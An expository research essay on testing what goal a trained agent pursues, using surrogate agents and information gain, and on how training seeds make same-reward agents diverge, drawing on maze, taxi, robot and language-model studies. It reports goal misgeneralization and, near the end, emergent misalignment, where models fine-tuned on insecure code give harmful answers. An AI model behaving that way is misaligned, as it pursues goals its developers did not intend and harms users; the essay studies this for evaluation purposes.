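# Agents trained on the same reward behave differently: how to allow for this when testing what goal an agent has

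## Predicting what an agent would do under each possible goal

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, and takes an action. It also receives a reward, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the subject, defines as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. Training changes the agent so that its total reward goes up. The people who run the training choose the reward, so they know exactly what it is, but they can't tell from it alone what the agent will pursue in a situation it never met in training, because several different goals could have earned the same reward there.

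Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, explain that the question matters because, if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal, people can predict what it will do in new situations, even when there are too many to test. They also derive limits on what can be predicted from behavior alone. In practice, the field is not close to those limits. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

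One way to test what goal an agent has is to predict what an agent with each possible goal would do in a new situation, then put the real agent in that situation and see which prediction is right. The predictions are hard to make because a trained agent's behavior depends on chance events in its training as well as on its reward.

### Policies, training runs and seeds

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some policies always pick the same action in the same situation. Others are stochastic. For example, the network might assign 70% to "left" and 30% to "up", and the program then picks between them at random with those probabilities.

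A training run is one complete training of an agent, including the network's architecture, the order of the data, any earlier stages of training, and the random seed. The seed is a number that starts the computer's pseudorandom number generator and fixes the sequence of numbers it produces. In the maze experiments described below, the seed determines the network's starting weights and which mazes the agent trains in. People usually pick seeds arbitrarily, without expecting any particular effect on the agent.

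### An agent trained to reach a yellow line

In the running example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in computer-generated mazes, each with a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. The agent sees only the maze's pixels and gets its reward when it reaches the line.

After training, the agent finds the line competently. It may have learned to seek lines or to seek yellow things. Its behavior in the training mazes can't show which, because every line there is yellow and the goal is always a line. Testing the agent in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem would distinguish the two possibilities.

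It is hard to predict whether an agent will follow color or shape when it has to choose between them. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested usually went for the gem, which suggests that color matters more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find colored shapes in a different set of mazes, then tested them on pairs of objects. Shape tended to drive these agents' choices more than color did. Brown and Young point out that each training maze had a single goal object, and that the training objective does not constrain what an agent does when it faces a new pair.

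### Wrong goal or lost ability

If the designers wanted lines and the agent chases gems, the failure is goal misgeneralization: in a new situation, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one the training reward expressed. Its competence distinguishes this failure from a loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner bot that knew the order. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent's goal misgeneralized, because it followed the new bot skillfully around every obstacle while accumulating negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map.

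Langosco and colleagues put numbers on the distinction in a small grid world. For each path, they calculated the probability that it came from something pursuing a goal, as opposed to an arbitrary policy. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location scored 0.9999. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else scored 0.07. Either one would earn little reward once the goal or the starting point moved. (*Goal-environment ambiguity* is the name that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives to training conditions that fit more than one goal, and it proves that training under them may end in goal misgeneralization.)

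To infer an agent's goal from its behavior, testers have to separate failures of capability from failures of goal. An agent that moves around the maze aimlessly will sometimes reach the gem before the line, and a careless tester would count that as evidence that it seeks yellow. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the yellow-line maze in a simpler form and therefore measured capability separately, by how long the agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average, and one that moves at random needs about 96.

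They also measured how often a competent agent hits the wrong object by accident. With an invisible object in the maze, an agent on its way to the yellow line stepped on the object about 20% of the time. Even an agent that wants only gems will therefore reach the gem first in only about 80% of mazes, so they treat 80% as a full preference.

### The procedure in four steps

Call the trained agent whose goal is unknown the *target agent*. The procedure for finding its goal goes as follows.

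1. **List the candidate goals.** These are the goals the target agent might have, each written as a reward function and each with a starting probability. In the maze, one candidate pays for reaching a line of any color and another pays for reaching anything yellow. Rewards that differ only in their units, or by a constant bonus everywhere, count as one candidate: Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they make the same behavior optimal in every environment.
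2. **Train a surrogate on each.** A surrogate is an agent trained on a candidate goal's reward to predict what an agent with that goal would do.
3. **Find a test where the surrogates differ.** A test is a situation, usually unlike training, in which the tester places the target agent and records its behavior. The maze with the red line and the yellow gem is a test if the line surrogate mostly reaches the line first and the yellow surrogate mostly reaches the gem first.
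4. **Run the target agent on the test and update by Bayes' rule.** Multiply each goal's probability by how often its surrogate produced the outcome that the target agent produced, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

No published study appears to carry out all four steps on a trained AI agent. The pieces come from separate literatures, and the oldest in this field is the idea of choosing environments to reveal an agent's reward. Amin and Singh compare this to a psychologist rearranging a maze to learn what motivates a mouse. They show that an experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a few to identify the reward as precisely as observing behavior allows. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) turns this into a loop of choosing an environment, observing an expert act in it, and updating beliefs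 about the expert's reward.

Neither of these methods needs surrogates, because each assumes a formula for behavior. Amin and Singh assume the agent acts optimally in every environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for mistakes, but still assume that the probability of each action depends on its true long-run value under the reward. Under assumptions like these, the reward and the environment determine the prediction, however the agent came to be. That is reasonable enough for a mouse in a familiar kind of maze, but much less safe for a neural network in a situation unlike its training, where it may do something that no formula based on its reward would predict.

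A tester can train surrogate agents on each candidate reward instead of using the formula. Langosco and colleagues mention this option in their definition of goal misgeneralization, where the probability of a path under a given reward could be the probability that an agent trained on that reward takes it. They add in a footnote that this is intractable to compute, which seems right for every possible path under every possible reward. But a tester who has two candidate goals and only wants to know which object the agent reaches first needs just two frequencies, and can estimate them by running the surrogates.

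Sometimes a person can work out what an agent would do under each candidate goal without using surrogates, which are meant for cases where nobody can. In another game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that had learned to move right would keep going, while one that had learned to move to the wall would stop there. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

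### How much a test can reveal

Many mazes would separate the line surrogate from the yellow surrogate a little, and a tester wants one that separates them a lot. The usual yardstick is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

in units of bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. At 80% and 20% the entropy is 0.72 bits, and at 100% and 0% it is zero, because nothing remains uncertain.

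*Goal information* is how much a test's outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about the agent's goal, measured in bits. Statisticians call the general quantity expected information gain. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, traces the quantity's use in choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

In the maze with the red line and the yellow gem, suppose that "seeks lines" and "seeks yellow" start out equally likely, so the tester has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. Suppose also that each surrogate reaches its own object first 80% of the time, the full preference that Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe. If the target agent reaches the gem first, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "seeks yellow" from 50% to 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If it reaches the line first, the probability of "seeks lines" rises to 80%, which leaves the same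 uncertainty. The goal information of the test is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

The same number comes out from the other direction, by looking at uncertainty about the outcome. Write $g$ for the goal, $x$ for the test and $y$ for its outcome. Then

$$\text{goal information}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_g p(g)\, H(y \mid g, x).$$

Before the test, gem and line are equally likely outcomes, so the first term is 1 bit. If the goal were known, the outcome probabilities would still be 80% and 20%, so the second term is 0.72 bits. This form is often easier to calculate. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) notes that the definition requires only a way to simulate hypotheses and outcomes together. A set of surrogates is one way to do this.

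The subtraction is needed because the first term alone would favor questions with noisy answers, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out. That paper uses the same formula to choose questions to ask a person about the reward they want. The maze equivalent of a question with noisy answers is a test with two objects that are irrelevant to both surrogates' goals. Each surrogate picks at random, so the outcome is as uncertain as it could be, but the goal information is zero. It is also zero in an ordinary training maze, where both surrogates head straight for the yellow line.

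Goal information is an average over outcomes, so a particular outcome can leave the tester less sure than before. For example, if a tester puts 80% probability on "seeks yellow" and then sees the agent reach the line first, they go back to 50/50.

### One surrogate per goal

A single run through the maze gives only 0.28 bits, but such tests are easy to repeat. Suppose the tester runs the target agent in ten such mazes and it reaches the gem first in eight. Each run where it reaches the gem first multiplies the odds in favor of "seeks yellow" by four, and each run where it reaches the line first divides them by four, so the odds become $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1, which looks conclusive.

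But the 4,096 to 1 figure rests on two surrogates, one for each goal. The 80% for the line surrogate describes one agent from one training run. A second agent trained on the same reward with a new seed might go for the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. If half of all agents trained on the line reward went for the gem in the test, the 4,096 to 1 would shrink to about 2 to 1. A tester with one surrogate per goal couldn't detect this, because the surrogates differ in both reward and training run, and either could be the reason they behave differently in the maze.

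*Action noise* is randomness in a fixed policy's actions across repeats of the same test. *Run spread* is variation in test behavior among agents trained on the same reward in different runs.

Repeating the test on the same agent averages out the randomness in its actions but doesn't reduce the differences between training runs. The same is true of image generators, for which *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in a standard quality score. Retraining the generator from a new seed changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing a new set of images from the same generator. Drawing ten times as many images from one training run made that run's score more precise but didn't reduce the gap between runs.

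Checking that both surrogates did well in training doesn't help much either. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six seeds of one speech-recognition model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. A tester who compares two surrogates in an unfamiliar maze faces the same risk, although the paper studied speech recognition rather than reinforcement learning agents, and measured error rates rather than goals.

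The obvious remedy is to train more than one surrogate per goal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model several times with the same recipe, and compares this to calibrating an instrument by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. In its earlier comparisons, the paper had assumed without checking that the same recipe would give the same score twice.

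The problem can be extreme in the yellow-line mazes. If the tester trains both surrogates in the original mazes, to keep their training as close as possible to the target agent's, "reach a line" and "reach something yellow" give reward at exactly the same moments. The two surrogates are then two runs on the same reward, and any difference between them in the test maze is spread between runs. Adding red lines and yellow gems to the surrogates' training would make the rewards differ, but it would also give the surrogates experience that the target agent never had.

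## Why one reward leaves many policies

Two agents trained on the same reward can behave differently because a reward seldom singles out one policy. Usually many policies earn the highest possible reward or come close to it. Some differ only in how they choose between actions that lead to equal reward, and others only in what they would do in situations that never come up in training. Training also stops a little short of the best possible result, so a run can end at any of several near-best policies. Details of the run, such as its seed, affect which one it reaches.

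A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%, so an agent gets a higher return by reaching the yellow line sooner. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### Ties between routes

Suppose the yellow line is two squares up and two squares to the right of the agent, with no walls in between. All six shortest routes earn the same return. One optimal agent may always go up first, and another right first. A third may choose between routes at random, in any proportions, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two actions each have a 50% chance of leading to a reward, and any probability of picking the first action is optimal.

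Ties can affect a test. If a gem lies two squares straight above the agent, an agent that goes up first will step on it on the way to the line, and one that goes right first will miss it, even though neither is seeking the gem.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) shows that, for agents that maximize their average reward per step, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can break an exact tie between optimal policies, leaving only one of them optimal. Exact ties are therefore probably rare in the physical world, where one route is nearly always slightly shorter, although they are common in mazes made of identical squares.

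A training algorithm may also favour some optimal policies over others. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) study a simple algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of how good each action is. They prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within a fixed distance of the optimal policy that chooses evenly among equally good actions. But with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that distance still allows a policy that takes the same one of two equally good routes almost every time, so the result doesn't guarantee that two runs will break a tie the same way.

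### Situations that never come up in training

Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability that a training episode starts in state $s$, and let $v^\pi(s)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ expects from there. The policy's training return is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_s p_0(s)\, v^\pi(s).$$

A state that the agent never visits has no effect on this sum, so the agent can do anything there without losing return.

The number of policies this allows grows quickly with the number of states that never come up in training. Suppose there are ten such states and the agent has four possible actions in each. Even if it always takes the same action in the same state, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways to choose its actions in those ten states. Policies that differ only in these choices behave identically in training, so if one of them is optimal there, they all are. In the yellow-line example, every maze with a red line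 and a yellow gem is a state that never comes up in training, and there are far more than ten such mazes.

Grand-Clément distinguishes optimal policies from *uniformly optimal* ones. An optimal policy has the highest return from the given starting states. A uniformly optimal policy has the highest return from every state, including those it would never reach from the given starting states. The two standards are the same if training can start in any state.

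Training return enforces only the first standard. Textbook algorithms find uniformly optimal policies because they calculate the best action in every state from a full description of the environment. But a neural network trained by trial and error learns only from the states it visits.

If training made agents uniformly optimal in test mazes as well as training mazes, the procedure for identifying goals would need only one surrogate per goal. Every agent trained to reach lines would head for the red line, and every agent trained to reach yellow things would head for the gem. Runs with the same goal would differ only in how they chose between equally good actions.

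The same gap appears in problems with continuous states. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study controllers that steer a system toward zero with a push that is a linear function of its current position. They show that if the training objective doesn't penalize pushing and all the training starts lie along one line through zero, infinitely many controllers minimize that objective. These controllers all push identically from the training starts but differ arbitrarily in other directions. Only one controller is optimal if pushing is always penalized and the training starts cover every direction.

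Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrate this with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal driver, changing only the random seed. They then used a program that works through every possible course of events to verify that 82 of the networks behaved identically on this task and always finished it, so no test on this task could have told them apart. But when they tried five of these networks on longer tasks, the results differed. With seven jobs, two of the five never finished, and the others finished with probabilities of 18%, 94% and 100%. These networks learned by imitation, not from a reward, and they differed in capability rather than in goal.

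### Stopping short of the best return

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. People stop it when the return is high enough or no longer rising, so the relevant set of policies is larger than the optimal ones. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, define the near-optimal set as

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi \in \mathcal{F} : V^* - V^\pi \le \varepsilon\},$$

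where $V^\pi$ is the policy's return, $V^*$ is the best possible return and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of policies under consideration. It can include every policy, or only those that a particular training procedure produces. The narrower class is the relevant one for run spread, because a policy that no training run would ever reach can't make two runs differ.

*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches for near-optimal policies that differ from each other. It expresses the margin as a fraction instead, accepting any policy that earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best return. A smaller $\alpha$ generally admits more policies.

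The margin matters most for situations that are rare in training. Suppose reaching a line gives a reward of 10, ignoring discounting, and one training maze in 200 is mixed, with both a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that reaches the line in every ordinary maze, but chases the gem and gets no reward in the mixed ones, averages 9.95. That is 99.5% of the best return, so this agent passes if training can stop at any return above 99% of the best. In general, if a situation comes up with probability $q$ and the agent can lose at most $L$ in it, the agent can do anything there as long as $qL \le \varepsilon$. Adding a few mixed mazes to the surrogates' training may therefore have little effect on how they behave in the test.

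### How a run ends at one policy

Ties, unvisited states and the margin explain why many policies are good enough under the same reward. Which of them a run reaches depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the order of its data and any earlier stages of training.

A simplified version of the steering problem shows how starting weights can matter. Suppose a controller has two adjustable numbers. One sets how hard it pushes back against horizontal displacement, and the other does the same for vertical displacement. If every training start lies on the horizontal axis, the vertical number never affects the training loss, so gradient descent leaves it at the value the seed gave it. Two runs with different seeds will steer identically in training but differently when started anywhere above the axis.

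Razin and colleagues initialize all their controllers at zero, which removes this source of variation. What their controllers do from new starting states then depends on the system being steered. If the system's own motion carries it from the training starting states into new directions, the controller learns something about those directions too, but otherwise it learns nothing about them.

A neural network uses the same weights in familiar and unfamiliar situations, so what an agent does in a new maze usually depends on how its network solved the training mazes. A learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Brown and Young note that their agents' preference for shape over color agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. A bias that comes from the architecture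 affects every run in the same way, so by itself it makes agents more similar.

Runs that differ only in their random seed can learn different policies. In the yellow-line mazes, the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a network can find the yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that this arbitrary choice of channel explains much of what their agents did in tests, though not for every agent. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel can detect both a yellow gem and a red line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect only the gem.

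Earlier training stages also affect an agent's preferences. Brown and Young trained some agents to find one object and then retrained them to find another. The agents continued to favor features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature such as color, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red things can find a second red object by its color, and so learns less about its shape. Surrogates trained from scratch may therefore differ systematically from a target agent that went through several stages.

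### Underspecification in machine learning

The same problem occurs outside reinforcement learning. Gross and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement of it for modern machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices then determine which model it returns, and the models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

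D'Amour and colleagues give the example of forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives the same growth rate, 0.3 per day, as a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days, so the early data can't be used to tell such pairs apart. The paper shows two fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting program's initial guess for $D$ determined which forecast it produced.

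They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the training data favor the wrong solution. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks improve its predictions on the training data. Every well-trained copy would then share the defect. With underspecification, some copies have the defect and others don't, so a tester has to train several copies to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

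### What unlimited training would fix

If training continued until the agent reached exactly the best return, the margin that lets it misbehave in rare situations would disappear. The agent that chased the gem in one maze out of 200 would no longer qualify, because its return of 9.95 is less than the best return of 10.

Longer training would not break ties, because tied policies earn exactly the same return. It would also leave the agent's behavior unconstrained in states it never visits. More training in the same kinds of mazes would never include a red line, so constraining what the agent does when it meets one takes new kinds of mazes. The effects of the seed and of earlier stages would also persist wherever several optimal policies remain. In the steering example, the vertical number would keep its starting value however long training lasted.

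### Many rewards for one policy

Conversely, many rewards can make the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh identify three causes. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Rewards that differ only in their units or by a constant bonus also fit the same policies, and the procedure counts them as one candidate. Finally, an environment may give the agent no chance to show which of two rewards it is pursuing.

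They illustrate the last cause with an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x in a grid. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also slightly rewarding and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behavior in that grid fits both explanations, but moving the walls could show which is right.

The yellow-line mazes have both ambiguities. The line reward and the yellow reward always coincide in training, so any policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. Some of these policies would go for the red line in the test, and others would go for the yellow gem.

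The test maze would resolve the ambiguity about rewards if the agent were sure to act optimally there, because the best object to choose differs between the two rewards. But two rewards that are equal in every training situation can differ only outside training, where training return does not constrain what the agent does.

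## How far agents trained on one reward diverge

Measuring how much behavior varies between training runs takes many runs and many repeats of the same test on each agent. A rare kind of behavior may never show up in a small number of runs, and randomness in their actions can make identical agents look different if each is tested only a few times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this variation unusually thoroughly in the yellow-line mazes, training over 1,000 agents and running them through more than 10 million test episodes.

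### A hundred agents trained to reach a yellow line

They could do this because they had simplified the mazes. The originals, by Langosco and colleagues, were up to 25 squares wide, and the agent saw them in images shrunk to a low resolution. Shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so the original agent may have gone for the gem in many mazes because it couldn't see the line. In the new version, every maze is five squares wide and has no dead ends, and the objects come in pure colors. Training an agent now takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

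Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, then tested them all in the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded each agent's capability and its preference, meaning the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. As before, 80% counts as a full preference. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so action noise can't explain large differences between agents.

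Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem. Several others were just as capable but had no preference. A tester who ran only this test might conclude that the seed matters little.

The same 100 agents varied much more in what they preferred when a green line replaced the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their capability and took far longer to reach anything.

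### What the color channel explains

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to the color channel through which each agent learned to detect yellow, red or green. They suspected that red and green lines gave different results because the mazes' background textures aren't spread evenly over the color channels, so they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the two colors became much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

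If the channel explanation is right, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variance in the preference for the yellow gem ($R^2 = 0.56$).

That is a fairly strong relationship, but it leaves 44% unexplained, and sampling error is too small to explain much of the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this agent may have learned the shape as well as a color.

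The channel explanation fits a further experiment less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel. They expected these agents not to misgeneralize, but when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why. Removing one known ambiguity from training therefore doesn't guarantee that runs will agree.

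### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behavior, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

One of the 512 agents, called Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. A third had no color preference and was highly capable in every test.

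The search covered thousands of measurements, so some oddities were to be expected. But Agent-439 was tested in too many mazes for its preference to be a fluke of testing. How common such agents are remains very uncertain. One case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 512, a batch of 100 agents would contain no such agent about 82% of the time.

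These results are weak evidence about large models because the agents are small networks in tiny mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also note that pure colors are rare in real images and that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

### Identical policies on a longer task

Comparing agents on a sample of mazes can't prove that they behaved identically in training. Gross and colleagues could prove it for the simulated taxi. They found ten groups of networks, with identical behavior within each group. The largest group was the 82 networks that always finished the five jobs.

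Gross and colleagues required the five networks they tried on longer tasks to differ in how much weight they gave to inputs such as fuel and position, so the five weren't a random sample of that group.

With six jobs, three of the five networks still always finished, and the other two finished with probabilities of 50% and 87.5%. With seven jobs, the probabilities ranged from 0% to 100%. With eight, only one network could finish, with a probability of 23%, and with nine none could. The spread in these probabilities was zero on the training task, the maximum possible on the moderately longer seven-job task, and zero again with nine jobs.

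The networks also made mistakes in different situations. Gross and colleagues built a combined policy that could take any action at least one of the five networks would take in the current situation. At least one way of choosing among those actions always finished the jobs, even when there were ten. Taking a majority vote on each action worked less well, always finishing seven jobs but never eight.

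These are differences in capability, but a tester who mistook a failure for a choice would read them as differences in goals.

### From simulation to real robots

Developers often train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on hardware, so robotics offers a natural test of agents outside training. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot arm to do tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole. They rewarded the policies mainly for finishing the task, gave smaller rewards for getting closer to finishing, and penalized jerky or unsafe movements. The reward didn't specify how the arm should turn the peg the right way round.

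Different seeds led to substantially different techniques. Some policies learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on the real robot, because it needs precise timing and an accurate gripper. Yin and colleagues therefore train several seeds, add random noise to each policy's actions in simulation, and use the policy that succeeds most often. They report that success under this noise correlates well with success on the real robot, but they give no success rates for individual seeds, so the size of the effect can't be judged from their report. *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022) had earlier found that its best seed in simulation did relatively poorly on the real robot.

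Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four versions of a policy called SmolVLA to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The versions used different seeds but learned from the same 200 human demonstrations, instead of from a reward. Their errors in predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings kept out of training differed by about 1%. But on the real robot, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten attempts. The recordings couldn't have revealed these failures to start, because the demonstrator always moved.

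With only ten attempts each, some of that difference could be action noise. Suppose agent $i$ starts with probability $p_i$, and the tester gives each agent $n$ attempts. Then the variance of the observed starting rates across agents is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{run spread}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{n}}_{\text{action noise}} .$$

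The observed variance across the four agents is 0.129, but it would be about 0.025 if they all had the same chance of starting. Subtracting an estimate of the action noise from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation between runs of roughly 33 percentage points, though an estimate from four agents is very rough.

Another kind of policy, ACT, varied less on the robot. Cowling trained four seeds of it for each amount of data. Their prediction errors on familiar data differed by 4% to 7%, more than SmolVLA's, but their success rates varied no more than chance would explain. The size of the differences in prediction error was therefore a poor guide to how much success rates would differ.

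A companion study with the same robot, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), shows how easily differences between training runs can be mistaken for an effect of the amount of training data. A third kind of policy succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts after training on 50 demonstrations, but in only 6 of 30 after training on 100. Most of the drop came from the policy trained with one seed, which failed all 20 of its attempts, while the policy trained with the other seed succeeded in 6 of 10.

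### Language models

The closest published parallel to comparing surrogates may be an experiment in *Why2Speak*. Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to follow a group conversation, reason in writing, and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They used two rewards, with three seeds for each. The first rewarded only correct decisions, and the second added a bonus for correct decisions that depended on the model's written reasoning.

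The *dependence gap* measures this dependence. It is the rate at which the decision changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning, minus the rate when the reasoning was cut off halfway. A positive gap means that the content of the reasoning influenced the decision.

The three runs on the accuracy reward alone had gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The three runs with the bonus had gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. On average, the bonus raised the gap by 0.056, but the runs without it differed from each other by up to 0.18. A tester who picked one run per reward at random would find a larger gap with the bonus in six of the nine possible pairings, a smaller gap in two and a tie in one.

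Each of the six gaps was individually statistically significant, including the negative one. Significance here was evidence that a gap would hold up on more conversations. A tester who took it as evidence about the reward could have reached opposite conclusions from different seeds.

Other evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another language model rated how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 10.

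Two models became significantly more misaligned from insecure code than from secure code on both seeds. Three did so on only one seed, and six on neither. The remaining model had results for only one seed. The table gives the misalignment effect (the secure version's average rating minus the insecure version's) for the six models where comparing seeds is most informative.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Difference between seeds | Significant misalignment |
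|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 | 1.36 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 | 0.19 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06 | 1.07 | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29 | 0.95 | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00 | 0.66 | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 | 0.70 | Neither seed |

The three models that were misaligned on one seed only are weak evidence that seeds differ. In all three, the effect pointed the same way on both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B only just missed significance on its weaker seed (p = 0.051). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported p-values imply that the difference of 0.95 between seeds has a standard error of about 1.4, so the two seeds may not differ at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest difference between seeds in the table, but it counts as consistent because both of its effects are large.

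Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classify as showing no emergent misalignment, shows the clearest sign of variation between runs. Its effect changed sign between seeds, and the difference of 0.70 is nearly three times the standard error that its p-values imply. With 11 models compared, one difference of that size is suggestive but not conclusive. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison also leaves out any variation that a new pretraining run would add.

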